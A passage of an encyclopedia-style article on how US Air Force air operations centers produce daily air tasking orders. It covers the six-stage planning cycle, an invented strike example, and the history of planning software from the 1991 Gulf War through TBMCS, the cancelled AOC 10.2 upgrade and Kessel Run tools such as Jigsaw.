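# Air Operations Center software and the automation of air tasking orders

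## How an air tasking order is made

An air tasking order (ATO) assigns missions to military aircraft in a campaign, usually for one day at a time. It specifies which unit flies, with which weapons, against which target, at what time and with whose support. An air operations center (AOC) is the headquarters that writes the order and then oversees the flying. Staffs have used purpose-built software for this work since the 1990s, and in 2025 and 2026 the US Air Force ran trials in which artificial intelligence drafted parts of the plan. Such software always takes over a particular step in a long process carried out by people, and each step has its own inputs, product and approving officer.

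### The commander and the center

A US military operation that draws on several services has a joint force commander, who is in charge of its land, sea and air forces. That commander can run the air effort through the headquarters staff but normally appoints an air component commander to do it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine in *Joint Air Operations* (2019), the job usually goes to whichever commander brings most of the aircraft and has the means to plan and control them. In practice, this tends to be an Air Force officer. According to a since-revised edition of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the same person nearly always commands both the Air Force's own units in a theater and the joint air effort. The air component commander usually controls the airspace and the air defenses as well.

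The air component commander sets the campaign's priorities with the joint force commander. The joint force commander decides how to divide the air effort among the campaign's aims, and either approves the target list or names someone to approve it.

The U.S. Air Force treats a center's equipment and software as one weapon system, called Falconer. Its manual for the center is *Operational Procedures-Air Operations Center (AOC)/Operations Center (OC)* (2024). Under the manual, a colonel runs the center and five divisions do most of the work, with lawyers, weather forecasters and other specialists attached. Three of the divisions differ mainly in how far ahead they look.

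The strategy division plans furthest ahead. One of its teams works on the long-range air plan, which covers operations more than 72 hours out, and on alternatives in case the situation changes. Another writes the commander's guidance for orders two to three days away, and a small group of analysts assesses whether the campaign is making progress. The combat plans division takes over about 48 hours before execution and builds the order. Its targeting effects team sorts the targets, its master air attack plan team matches aircraft to them, and a third group arranges airspace, air defense and communications. A production team then writes the order from their work. The combat operations division manages the current order, which is normally in force for 24 hours. Its officers follow the missions as they fly and amend the order when circumstances change.

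The other two divisions work across that whole span. The intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance division studies the enemy, prepares target information, runs reconnaissance and assesses the damage after a strike. Many of its people work on the other divisions' teams. The air mobility division plans airlift, aerial refueling and medical evacuation in a parallel process, and the production team merges its missions into the order. Liaison teams from the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and special operations forces also have desks in the center, because their commanders nominate targets, ask for air support and lend aircraft.

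The staff and its functions do not all have to be in one building. Spreading them over several places makes the headquarters harder to knock out, and this "distributed control" is a dominant theme of the U.S. Air Force's *AFDP 3-0.1, Command and Control*.

### The six stages

Joint doctrine divides the work into six stages that form the air tasking cycle. That doctrine dates from July 2019, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025) still lists it as current. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that the service released a new edition of its targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026, partly to clarify how targets move through the six stages. NATO air staffs use their own six-phase cycle, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Air and Space Operations* outlines.

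The cycle begins with objectives, effects and guidance. This stage draws on the joint force commander's aims and what the staff has learned from missions already flown, and it produces the air apportionment decision and the air operations directive. The apportionment decision divides the air effort, by priority or by percentage, among objectives such as attacking the enemy's air defenses and supporting the army. The strategy division drafts it, the air component commander recommends it and the joint force commander decides. The air operations directive is the air component commander's written guidance for a given order. It sets out the commander's intent, the objectives and tasks in order of priority, and the measures the staff will later use to judge success. The strategy division writes the directive and the air component commander approves it.

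Target development comes next. Land, sea, air and special operations commanders submit lists of targets they want struck, and the targeting effects team screens them against the directive to check that each target serves one of the day's tasks. The team also considers whether an attack would produce the intended effect and whether anyone could collect evidence to show that it did. It consults a no-strike list and a restricted target list, removes duplicates, and ranks the remaining targets.

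The result is the joint integrated prioritized target list, a ranked list of everything the joint force means to engage in that period. Planners normally draw a "cut line" across the draft where they expect the available aircraft to run out. A target above the line will probably be attacked, though bad weather, a broken aircraft or a more urgent target can still prevent it. The chief of combat plans approves the draft for submission. Final approval comes from the joint force commander or a representative, often a targeting board with members from the different forces.

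In the third stage, weaponeering and allocation, the planners turn the target list into a plan for particular aircraft. Weaponeering means working out which weapon, and how many, will have the desired effect on a target. For each target, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for recommended aimpoints, a weapon and fuse setting, the probability of achieving the effect, and any concern about harm to nearby civilians and property. In allocation, the air component commander converts the apportionment decision into a number of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) for each type of aircraft and each objective. To make that possible, every force with aircraft reports what it can offer and what help it needs, normally at least 36 hours before the order takes effect. The center can reply with a message that confirms or changes the offer.

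The master air attack plan (MAAP) combines both streams, matching the available aircraft and weapons to the approved targets and spacing the missions through the day. It is often more graphical than written. The planners must also use the same limited pool to provide tankers, aircraft that suppress enemy air defenses, fighters that guard friendly airspace and reconnaissance flights. They seldom wait for the final target list; the targeting team can give them the draft to start with.

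The air component commander approves the plan after a briefing, and the U.S. Air Force requires the chief of combat plans to have procedures for getting that approval before order production starts. By then, officers well below the commander have already decided most of the pairings of aircraft and targets. The briefing summarizes their work so that the commander can see the whole day's flying and judge it in one sitting.

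In the fourth stage, production and dissemination, the production team merges the attack plan with the missions of the mobility division, other services and allies. The team checks the result for errors, transmits it as the air tasking order on the air component commander's authority, and collects confirmations of receipt. Each center must also keep a backup procedure for producing and distributing the order when its main software is down.

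Crews need two companion documents with the order. The airspace control order sets out which routes, altitudes and zones are active and when, so that aircraft and missiles do not conflict. Each day's airspace control order applies a standing airspace control plan that the joint force commander has approved. Airspace managers in the combat plans division approve each order on behalf of the officer responsible for the airspace, usually the air component commander. The special instructions (SPINS) contain the rules common to many missions: rules of engagement, procedures for identifying aircraft, radio frequencies, and the boundaries of air defense sectors. Air Force procedure names no single approver for the SPINS, so each center specifies in its own operating procedures which level of command may approve them.

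In the fifth stage, execution, units plan their own flights in detail and fly the missions in the published order, and crews report back. The combat operations division takes charge of the order, and the air component commander directs execution. The air component commander may redirect any aircraft that other commanders have handed over for joint use, but some aircraft appear in the order only so that everyone knows where they are. To redirect one of those, the air component commander needs the consent of the commander who owns it or of the joint force commander.

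Assessment is the sixth and last stage of the cycle, although in practice it continues throughout. At the tactical level, analysts use in-flight reports, mission reports and imagery to establish whether weapons hit and whether the target still functions. At the operational level, the strategy division's analysts ask three questions set out in the U.S. Air Force's manual: whether the force is carrying out its tasks as planned, whether those tasks are achieving the objectives, and whether the chosen measures reflect what the commander wants. The analysts then make recommendations, which the strategy division clears with the air component commander or the head of the center, as the case requires, and forwards to the joint force commander. These recommendations inform the next round of guidance.

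### Why planning starts three days ahead

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a cycle of 72 hours from first guidance to first takeoff "fairly standard", but also mention planning cycles of up to 96 hours. *The Tasking Cycle*, an older U.S. Air Force doctrinal text, gives a range of 44 to 96 hours. The 72-hour figure is therefore a convention, and each theater's plans set the exact times. The Air Force attributes both the one-day order and the multi-day process behind it to physical constraints.

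Some of those constraints are visible in the stages themselves. Commanders in different headquarters have to nominate targets, and a board has to meet to approve them. Offers of aircraft have to arrive a day and a half ahead. Crews need the order early enough to plan a flight, ground staff need time to fit the right bombs, and the land and sea forces build their own plans around the order. Software can shorten some of this process by matching aircraft to targets faster than a planning team can, but it does not reduce the time needed to move a tanker to another base or make the board meet sooner.

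Each order takes about three days to make and the campaign needs a new one every day, so several are always in progress. The Air Force puts the number at five. On Day 10 of a campaign, the staff assesses the missions of Day 9, carries out the order for Day 10, writes and sends out the order for Day 11, settles the target list for Day 12, and drafts the directive for Day 13.

One consequence is a delay before results can shape new plans. The staff assesses Day 10's results on Day 11, while it is drafting the directive for Day 14. It can still use new information in the orders for the days between, but only by amending work already under way. Another consequence is that some targets are found too late to include in a plan or an order. These fall to dynamic targeting, which the combat operations division handles by changing the published order. Targets found in time are handled through deliberate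 targeting. The U.S. Air Force warns in its targeting doctrine against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets if they know about them early enough.

Bombers based far outside the theater may have to take off before the center has published the order for their mission, so the staff must send them updates during the flight.

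### One strike, from nomination to order

An invented mission shows how the products fit together. Every number in it is made up, and the steps follow the doctrine.

On Day 7, the strategy division drafts the directive for Day 10. The directive's third task is to stop rail supply to the enemy's northern front. The land commander, whose troops face that front, nominates a railway bridge as a target and states the desired effect, that no trains cross it for at least a week. The naval commander has nominated the same bridge.

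On Day 8, the targeting effects team merges the two nominations. It confirms that striking the bridge would support the third task and that the bridge is on neither the no-strike list nor the restricted list. To check the result of the strike, it plans a reconnaissance pass to count trains. The bridge ranks 41st on a draft list of 120 targets. The team expects the available aircraft to reach about the 90th target, so the bridge is well above the cutoff. The targeting board approves the list.

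The weaponeers now work out how to break the bridge. It stands on two piers, and they estimate that one guided bomb has a 70 percent chance of bringing down the pier it is aimed at. If the bombs succeed or fail independently, two aimed at the same pier have a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of both failing, and so a 91 percent chance of bringing it down. The weaponeers recommend four bombs, two for each pier, which gives a chance of about 83 percent (0.91 × 0.91) of bringing down both. A village lies 400 meters to the east, so they also restrict the direction of attack and specify a delayed fuse to contain the blast.

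The attack planners assign two F-15E strike fighters to carry the four bombs, two on each. The fighters' base is too far away for a round trip without refueling in the air. A surface-to-air missile battery covers the approach, so the pair needs an aircraft to jam the battery's radar. Enemy fighters are within reach, so the pair also needs two escorts, which need fuel too.

Before the strike, the two bombers need 8,000 pounds of fuel each and the two escorts 6,000 each, for a total of 28,000. Afterwards the bombers need another 6,000 each and the escorts 4,000 each, for a total of 20,000. The group therefore needs 48,000 pounds, but the tanker on the nearest refueling orbit will have only 40,000 left after refueling other missions. The planners could drop the escorts, take fuel from a mission lower on the list or look for another tanker. They find one on a southern orbit and send the aircraft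 there on the way home. This determines the route out and the airspace they will need.

The air component commander hears the briefing and approves the plan. On Day 9 the production team publishes the order, which includes the bridge as one entry. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the database behind the order holds bases, units, aircraft, mission types, call signs and identification codes. The U.S. Air Force expects duty officers to know each mission's ordnance, primary and secondary targets, tanker orbits before and after the strike, the fuel it takes on and its electronic warfare support. Those fields, plus times and an escort, make up an entry like the one below, which a unit would receive as part of a formatted message.

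| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Unit and base | 501st Squadron, Westfield |
| Call signs and identification | Anvil 11 and 12, with a transponder code for each |
| Aircraft | Two F-15E |
| Mission type | Interdiction (attack on supplies before they reach the front) |
| Ordnance | Two guided bombs per aircraft, delayed fuse |
| Primary target | Railway bridge, north and south piers |
| Time on target | 02:10 to 02:15 |
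| Secondary target | Rail yard 40 km to the south |
| Tanker before the strike | Barrel 21, northern orbit, 01:10, 16,000 pounds |
| Tanker after the strike | Barrel 35, southern orbit, 02:50, 12,000 pounds |
| Escort | Lance 31 and 32, two fighters |
| Electronic warfare support | Static 41, jamming from 02:00 to 02:25 |

The entry must agree to the minute with the separate entries for both tankers, the escorts and the jamming aircraft. The airspace control order has to activate both refueling orbits, open a corridor through the zone where friendly missile batteries may fire, and reserve a block of altitude over the bridge. The crews find their radio frequencies and rules of engagement in the special instructions. If the land commander asks for the bridge to be struck half an hour later, someone has to change all five entries and the airspace timings, then check whether the tankers will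 still have fuel to give at the new time.

Much of the reasoning stays in the working papers. The entry does not show that the bridge ranked 41st, that the chance of dropping both piers was 83 percent, or that the planners considered sending the bombers without an escort. The bombs fall at 02:10 on Day 10. A reconnaissance aircraft photographs the bridge after sunrise, and on Day 11 the analysts report one pier down, the other damaged and no trains moving. The week without rail traffic that the land commander asked for has at least begun, and the targeting team has to decide whether to put the damaged bridge on the list for Day 13.

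## From paper orders to an aging computer system, 1991 to 2017

### The order in the Gulf War

The three-day cycle was already in use in January 1991, when a U.S.-led coalition began bombing Iraq and the Iraqi army occupying Kuwait. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, the air component commander, ran the campaign from Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. The daily order was a 600-page computer printout, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch*. The U.S. Department of Defense's official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* counts 2,759 planned sorties in the order for the first day of the war and 2,900 in the order for the second. By January, each order also contained more than 900 radio frequencies.

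The Computer Assisted Force Management System (CAFMS), a network of terminals with formatting software, organized, printed and transmitted the air tasking order. The planning happened earlier and mostly on paper. Lieutenant Colonel David Deptula, who led the planning for targets in Iraq, set out each day's attacks in a "master attack plan". He devised this document for the campaign, and it was the forerunner of the MAAP. The planners updated it by hand. A night shift copied its contents onto worksheets, picked aimpoints and grouped the aircraft into packages. Another office added call signs, transponder codes and tanker tracks and typed the result into CAFMS. After the war, Deptula proposed an interactive database for the attack list that could take in damage reports and new targets.

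CAFMS could reach the air bases and the Marine Corps' control center, but not the Navy's aircraft carriers, which had no CAFMS terminals and lacked the high-capacity satellite equipment needed for such a long message. At first, operators in Riyadh punched the order onto paper tape and gave it to a Navy communications van. The van sent it by satellite to a switching center on Guam, which relayed it by satellite to the ships. This was too slow, and three other electronic routes worked no better. The fastest method proved to be flying paper copies out to the carriers on S-3 aircraft. The Air Force and the Navy had already put CAFMS on a command ship, the USS Mount Whitney, in 1989 and successfully sent it an order of 1,000 sorties, but neither service asked to install it on other ships.

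The staff had spent five months preparing the first two days of the war, and those days went largely as planned. The third day's order was the first they had to write during the fighting. It was due at 18:00. At 22:00 it was 30 to 40 percent complete, and Major General John Corder, Horner's deputy commander for operations, sent it out unfinished. Corder recalled that turning the attack plan into an order took nine to ten hours instead of the expected two to three. Assigning tankers caused much of the trouble. The attack plan did not list them, so officers who barely knew the plan had to match tankers to strike aircraft on a tight schedule, and some tankers ended up in the wrong places. Corder also remembered many canceled strike packages, but the change records contain only about 35 cancellations. The survey team suspected that the missing missions had never been included in the order.

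For three weeks the air tasking order came out between 18:00 and 21:00. Brigadier General Buster Glosson, who headed campaign planning, wanted it by 17:00 at the latest. An order published at 21:00 left squadrons eight hours to prepare before the flying day began, instead of the 13 to 16 hours allowed by the schedule drawn up in 1990.

Glosson blamed the volume of work. The planning system could support at most 2,400 sorties a day, and by the tenth day he was asking for more than 3,000. The U.S. Department of Defense survey team also pointed to the planners' own behavior. Until December 1990 they had to stop changing an order at a fixed hour on the day before it took effect. A reorganization dropped that rule, and from the third day of the war Glosson's planners changed an average of more than 500 sorties a day. Each change affected the missions linked to it, so late changes made more work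 for the people finishing the order. Faster software would have helped with the typing but would not have prevented this extra work. In one effective remedy that involved no software, the planners stopped tying tankers to particular strike packages and stationed them on set tracks instead, which saved 20 to 40 tankers a day.

Other services found ways around the process. A Marine officer told Proceedings, a naval professional magazine, that the Marines wrote enough flexibility into their part of the order for their commander to do whatever he wanted, and then relied on the special instructions. The Navy at first listed exactly what it planned to fly, but after a few days it copied the Marines.

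### CTAPS, TBMCS and the attack plan toolkit

The next system was the Contingency Theater Automated Planning System (CTAPS), a portable network of workstations that linked databases of aircraft, weapons, terrain and targets. It was newly complete in March 1998, as planners prepared for possible strikes on Iraq, according to Route Fifty's *DOD task order system is ready for Iraq air strikes* (1998). The air tasking order still ran to several hundred pages, but staff could now build it from linked records instead of with grease pencils and butcher paper.

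Even with the records linked, planners still had to decide which aircraft should attack which target. A 1994 Air Combat Command definition, reproduced in AIAI's *Develop Master Air Attack Plan*, gives them that job. They produced a rough flow of missions through the day, which someone then had to turn into exact entries.

The Air Force introduced the Theater Battle Management Core System (TBMCS) in 2000 after five years of development, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. U.S. Air Force budget documents list its functions: producing the air tasking order and sending it to wings and units, planning air defense, keeping aircraft apart, and targeting and weaponeering. The 2000 release also included aircraft carriers. According to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2005), their absence from the 1991 systems was a major reason for building TBMCS. Requests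 from users led to more tools, including one that helped planners choose a weapon for each target and another that analyzed the airspace for conflicts.

The attack plan moved to computers later. During the first part of the war in Afghanistan, the staff planned with large maps and yellow sticky notes posted around the operations center. Route Fifty's *Service takes aim with air-planning app* (2003) dates the change to December 2002, when the Master Air Attack Plan Toolkit went into use for that war. Air Force programmers had built it on an existing Defense Department analysis program. SpaceDaily's *Software Improves Accuracy Quickens Air War Planning* (2003) reported that they had also tested it in 2002 in an experiment at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The toolkit was close to the interactive database that Deptula had asked for eleven years earlier.

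The toolkit showed planners live data on targets, aircraft and timings in tables, timelines and maps. They built missions and packages by dragging items together. *Intelligent Pairing Assistant (IPA) Air Operations Center (AOC)*, a page by Stottler Henke, a company that made an add-on for the toolkit, describes this process. The finished missions went into the order. This saved planners from copying from the wall and made mistakes less likely, but they still had to think of each mission.

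*Dynamic Air Battle Planning* (2006), a short technical article, describes order-writing software that used linear programming, a mathematical method for handling many numerical limits at once. The software used it only to test whether a proposed mission was valid, and could not determine whether the whole order made the best use of the available aircraft and weapons. In the invented bridge strike described earlier, this check could reject a plan that drew 48,000 pounds of fuel from a tanker with 40,000 left, but someone would still have to think of using the tanker on the southern orbit. The check also would not show that the same two bombers could have done more good against another target.

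The article was promoting a rival product from a Texas company, 21st Century Technologies, and emphasizing the existing software's shortcomings served that purpose. But Stottler Henke's add-on also suggests that those shortcomings were real. It was designed to help planners choose quickly among available missions, and planners would have had little need for it if the toolkit had already done so.

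By the early 2010s TBMCS needed replacing. AFCEA described a planned overhaul built around a new Air Tasking Order Management System (ATOMS), due to be finished by March 2015. ATOMS was to replace three programs, which Airforce Technology lists as the Theater Air Planner, the Execution Management Re-Planner and the attack plan toolkit. In October 2015 Lockheed Martin (2015) announced a contract to update ATOMS, which the company described as a replacement for part of TBMCS. The operations center in Qatar was still using TBMCS to build its air tasking order in 2021.

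### Research on automatic planning

In the 1990s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, ran a more ambitious program named after the joint force air component commander. Its original purpose was to apply planning and scheduling methods from artificial intelligence to air operations.

Two of its tools dealt with the broad campaign plan. The Strategy Development Assistant supported planners at the start, when they were still defining aims in general terms. It drew on a written-out theory of how to plan an air campaign and on Loom, a language for storing knowledge in a form that programs can reason with. ISI's *JFACC and Loom* describes that early phase as ill-structured, which suggests it would be hard to automate. The other tool, INSPECT, looked for faults in air campaign plans that people had written. Its developers demonstrated it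 at the Air Force's first Expeditionary Force Experiment in 1998. IKCAP's *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid* records that DARPA's program then paid to move INSPECT into a larger planning tool, which was on the way to becoming part of TBMCS.

Neither tool matched aircraft to targets, which took most of the labor. DARPA also shifted the program from artificial intelligence to control theory, the mathematics of steering a system by measuring its behavior and correcting it. The program then tested whether control theory could improve military command at all, and it was far from producing software that a center could install.

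DARPA's next attempt was closer to the daily work of air tasking. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the agency invited proposals for JAGUAR, short for "Joint Air/Ground Operations: Unified, Adaptive Replanning" (*Joint Air/Ground Operations*, 2003). It argued that keeping the initiative in war depended on synchronizing very large air operations flexibly and reliably. That autumn the Air Force's research laboratory awarded five contracts worth up to about $36.5 million. Officials hoped to automate more of the tasking process and cut staff, according to Nextgov's *Air Force awards JAGUAR contracts* (2003).

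Lockheed Martin (2003) won one of the contracts, worth $8 million over 54 months, and proposed software to take over routine functions such as monitoring and replanning missions. The company said that as many as 800 people were then overseeing up to 2,000 missions a day. These figures come from a contractor's press release, but the choice of problem was sound, because the 1991 staff had struggled more with repairing a plan several hundred times a day than with writing one.

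Neither program became the centers' standard planning tool. When the Air Force set out to renew TBMCS, the programs it planned to replace were ordinary ones, including the drag-and-drop toolkit. The reasons are partly inferred. The tools of the 1990s helped with strategy, which involves few people and much argument, but not with the pairing and scheduling that took up most of the staff's hours. Automatic replanning needs current and consistent data on every aircraft, tanker, weapon and airspace block, and in an operations center those data were spread across dozens of programs that different offices owned. The toolkit required much less. It ran on software the department already had, and a planner who noticed a wrong number could work around it. Later methods for composing a plan by computer need the same kind of data as automatic replanning.

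### The AOC 10.2 upgrade

The Air Force put its biggest effort of the period into those dozens of programs. The center's software at the time, AOC 10.1, combined 43 applications, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *A Critical Change to the Air Operations Center–Weapon System Increment 10.2 Program* (2017). Several Air Force, Army and joint organizations each maintained some of them. The applications were getting harder to fit together, and their security weaknesses would eventually make the system unsustainable.

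AOC 10.2 was meant to integrate 48 applications into a single system. Its designers chose a service-oriented architecture, in which programs offer their functions to one another as services. The Air Force expected this to make the system easier to update and its security easier to improve as threats changed. The upgrade would have made it easier for planners to move data between programs, but its stated purposes did not include composing attack plans for them.

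The Air Force settled on 10.2 in 2007 and moved it into full development in October 2013, with Northrop Grumman as the main contractor. By 2016 the estimated cost of development had almost doubled. The Department of Defense Inspector General compared the estimates in two reports to Congress:

| Cost estimate, $ millions | 2013 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and testing | 375 | 745 | +370 |
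| Procurement | 439 | 434 | −5 |
| Operation and support | 1,896 | 2,396 | +500 |
| Total | 2,710 | 3,575 | +865 |

Development costs doubled, and the expected cost of running the system grew by more. The decision to begin initial production slipped three years, from January 2016 to January 2019, and the Air Force would have to keep paying for 10.1 in the meantime.

According to the Inspector General, the two main causes were that Air Force officials had underestimated the program's complexity and that the contractor had too few people with the right skills. The complexity came from the same divided ownership that had made 10.1 hard to maintain. The program office did not maintain the 48 applications, so when two of them failed to work together, it could not change either one. The contractor also assembled each version of the software by a slow, error-prone manual process, gave security too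 little priority, and was slow to expand its team from 9 people to 40. It received formal warnings from the government in September 2014 and September 2015 and satisfied neither.

In its November 2016 report to Congress, the Air Force still defended the program, arguing that upgrading 10.1 would cost more and take longer. In May 2017 the Inspector General accepted that the service had taken corrective action, and made no recommendations. Work had already stopped by then. Congress had declined to shift money to keep the program going, and the Air Force had announced a stop-work order in April (Defense News, *Air force cancels Air Operations Center 10.2 contract, starts new Pathfinder effort*, 2017). The service terminated the contract on July 13.

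An Air Force spokeswoman, Captain Emily Grabowski, said the service wanted to deliver new software faster through a project called AOC Pathfinder, according to *Air Force Cancels Northrop Air Operations Network Upgrade* (2017). Pathfinder, which grew into Kessel Run, would use "agile" methods, releasing software in small pieces and revising it often. In later budget documents, the Air Force blamed the old way of buying software, which took years to deliver anything. Senator John McCain said the Air Force had spent over half a billion dollars in ten years without getting any meaningful capability, in a statement quoted in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*.

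### What planners had in 2017

The cancellation left the centers with AOC 10.1, which was still the fielded version in February 2026. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, called it a "system of systems". The Air Force assessed two updates to it in late 2016 and spring 2017. The first was meant to correct known software faults, refresh the applications and tighten security, and the second included better encrypted access. Both were maintenance updates that did not change the method of planning.

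Within that method, software stored the target and aircraft data, helped choose weapons, looked for airspace conflicts, tested whether a mission was feasible, and formatted and transmitted the order. The slow parts came between these functions. People composed the attack plan one mission at a time, choosing the aircraft, grouping them into packages and finding the tankers. They also had to work across programs that did not fit together well. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFCENT Can Now Generate Air Tasking Orders in the Cloud* noted in 2021 that TBMCS needed large numbers of personnel and different computer systems.

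Making changes was the other slow task, for much the same reason as in 1991. A program could flag when a change put two aircraft in the same airspace or left a strike without its tanker, but a planner still had to work out how to fix the problem.

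## Kessel Run's tools, 2017 to 2025

The software that the Air Force turned to after AOC 10.2 began as a few small projects in Qatar. In early 2017 the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), a Pentagon office in Silicon Valley that brings commercial technology into the military, was building tools for the operations center at Al Udeid Air Base. The center, the 609th, plans air operations across the Middle East for U.S. Air Forces Central (AFCENT) and was then running the air campaign against the Islamic State. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, AFCENT's commander, said he could not fix every tool during a war, so DIUx was helping with the most urgent ones, according to the trade publication Breaking Defense.

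The first tool went into service in March 2017, a month before the Air Force stopped work on 10.2. The DIUx work then led to a project called AOC Pathfinder, which became a permanent unit named Kessel Run, after a smuggling route in the *Star Wars* films. Kessel Run is part of the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys and maintains the service's equipment. The unit's airmen, civil servants and support contractors write much of the code themselves. According to AFCENT, Kessel Run has also maintained TBMCS since 2017, so it is responsible for both the old order-writing system and its replacement.

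Block 20 is the Air Force's name for the new software as a whole. Most centers still run the older software, AOC 10.1, which appears in test documents as Increment 10.1.

### Jigsaw, the tanker planner

Tankers had caused much of the trouble with the daily order in 1991, and until 2017 the staff at Al Udeid still planned them by hand. Five or six people spent upward of eight hours a day moving magnets around a large whiteboard to show which aircraft would refuel from which tanker, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Forward Deployed* (2018). The method was called "Gonkulator", according to Acquisition Talk's *The story of US Air Force's Kessel Run* (2021). Colonel Mike Drowley, AFCENT's chief of staff, recalled that a change two hours into the work could mean wiping the board and starting again.

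One change could disrupt so much because every entry on the board depended on others. A tanker takes off with a fixed load of fuel and burns part of it to stay airborne, so the longer it flies, the less it can give other aircraft. The receivers (the aircraft taking on fuel) have to arrive during the tanker's scheduled time on its track, a reserved stretch of airspace, and take turns. They also have to match the tanker's equipment. Most Air Force jets take fuel through a rigid boom that an operator steers into them, while Navy and Marine Corps jets fly a probe into a basket at the end of a hose. Moving one pair of fighters to a different tanker therefore changes two fuel totals, two queues and perhaps the fighters' route.

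Jigsaw put the board on a double touch screen. Its developers had a working version in under four months. When a planner moves a mission's icon, the program recalculates the plan. Major Derrick Baker, who coordinated refueling at the center, said the results covered everything from a tanker's remaining fuel to the available airspace. The calculation must also include time, since the remaining fuel depends on it. Baker did not mention receiver type, so it is unclear whether the early version rejected a mismatched pair or relied on the planner to notice.

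A tool of this kind recalculates the fuel after every change, but the planner has to work out which tankers to use. In the invented bridge strike, the group needs 28,000 pounds of fuel before the strike and 20,000 after it, and the nearest tanker, on the northern orbit, can give 40,000. If the planner assigns both refuelings to that tanker, the program shows a shortfall of 8,000 pounds. If the planner drags the second refueling to the tanker on the southern orbit, the program shows 12,000 pounds left on the northern one.

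The first version of Jigsaw calculated the consequences of a plan that a person had written. Baker said it removed tedious arithmetic and some chances for error, and let planners redo a plan in minutes instead of hours.

Officials and reporters have put different numbers on the savings:

| Account | Planning before | Planning after | Fuel saved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrigian, soon after launch | Not given | Not given | 350,000 pounds |
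| Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018 | 5 or 6 people, 8 hours or more | 1 or 2 people, 2 to 3 hours | 400,000 to 500,000 pounds |
| Acquisition Talk, 2021 | 6 people, 8 hours | 1 person, 3 hours | 400,000 to 500,000 pounds |
| Air Force energy office | 8 to 12 hours | 4 hours | 180,000 gallons (about 1.2 million pounds) |

The last row comes from *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency*, a 2020 article in which Corrie Poland, a writer for the Air Force's operational energy office, reviewed the office's work.

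On the 2018 figures, the daily job fell from at least 40 person-hours to at most six, a cut of 85 percent or more. A computer that adds up fuel and redraws a board could plausibly save that much labor, and several people who used or supervised the tool gave similar accounts.

The energy office's figure for fuel savings is more than twice the earlier ones, but the gap is smaller when measured per canceled flight. Jigsaw saves fuel mainly by letting the center launch fewer tankers. Acquisition Talk reports one fewer refueling aircraft. If that means one a day, each canceled flight saved 57,000 to 71,000 pounds. The energy office counted 1.8 fewer tanker sorties a day, along with nine fewer aircrews, and its figure implies savings of about 96,000 pounds per sortie. Both amounts are plausible for a large aircraft on a long mission, so the accounts may describe different periods. But nobody has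 published the method behind either figure, and the number of tankers a center needs also varies with the intensity of the fighting.

Claims in dollars are even looser. Early accounts put the weekly saving at $750,000 to $1 million, or about $13 a gallon, which is several times the usual price of jet fuel and presumably includes the cost of flying the tankers. By 2021 Kessel Run was crediting Jigsaw with more than $500 million in saved fuel costs, according to AFLCMC's *Kessel Run delivers JIGSAW to NATO forces*, which announced the tool's sale to two NATO units. Even $1 million a week from March 2017 to the end of 2021 would total only about $250 million. The larger total would require either the higher fuel estimate or savings at other centers.

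### Automatic tanker planning

In 2020 the energy office paid for a feature that would draw up the tanker schedule itself. The office expected this "auto-planning" to cut the work to less than 30 minutes and make the schedule another 10 percent more efficient, which would remove five tankers from an average day's order. Roberto Guerrero, the official in charge of operational energy, hoped for 10 to 15 percent. He said weekly savings at Al Udeid could rise from about 200,000 gallons of fuel to about a million, according to Federal News Network.

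These forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. If the existing tool saved 1.8 tankers by making the fleet 3.6 percent more productive, an average order had about 50 tanker sorties, and a 10 percent gain would save about five. If fuel savings grow in proportion, a 10 percent gain would bring the weekly total to roughly 750,000 gallons, and a 15 percent gain would bring it to just over a million. Guerrero's forecast of a million gallons therefore depends on a gain near the top of the range. The officials made all of these estimates in advance and never published a measured result to compare with them.

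Auto-planning changes the planner's job more than the touch screen did. Planners using the original Jigsaw made every pairing in a schedule themselves and knew the reason for each one. With auto-planning, they receive a finished schedule and have to decide whether to trust it. Refueling is a good task to try this on because fuel, times and tracks are all numbers, so anyone can check whether a schedule breaks a limit.

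### Tools for targets and missions

By February 2018 the staff at Al Udeid were using about six DIUx programs. One of them, Raven, helped the targeting effects team prepare targets. Major Eric Bow, the team's chief, had previously spent most of the day copying and pasting. Information arrived by telephone and email, and the staff put it into slides and spreadsheets. Raven kept the material in one place and cut 12 hours of work to three or four. The time saved was clerical, and Bow's team still had to decide whether a target belonged on the list.

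Chainsaw helped the combat operations division with dynamic targeting. Captain David Wesalo, the Marine who led that work at the center, said it combined "a ton of programs into one" and cut a process from an hour or two to minutes. He did not specify the process, but it most likely became faster because officers no longer had to look up each aircraft, target and airspace block in a separate program while the target was moving.

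The developers completed the first usable version of Chainsaw in mid-November 2017, 120 days after the idea, and by February Wesalo had sent the programmers about 50 suggestions. Wesalo compared the first version to a skateboard that would become a Ferrari in stages. Drowley estimated that the first version of a tool was usually about 60 percent of a solution. Airmen traveled to Silicon Valley to learn how software companies work, and programmers went to Qatar to watch operations.

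The third important application, Slapshot, builds the master air attack plan, and planners used it mainly for fighters and bombers. In August 2021 they also used it for the evacuation of Kabul, when transport aircraft were leaving the city's airport every 45 minutes. Kessel Run's programmers repeatedly revised Slapshot during the airlift to meet the planners' changing needs, according to DVIDS, the military's media service. TBMCS users had no comparable way to get improvements.

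### KRADOS and its shared data

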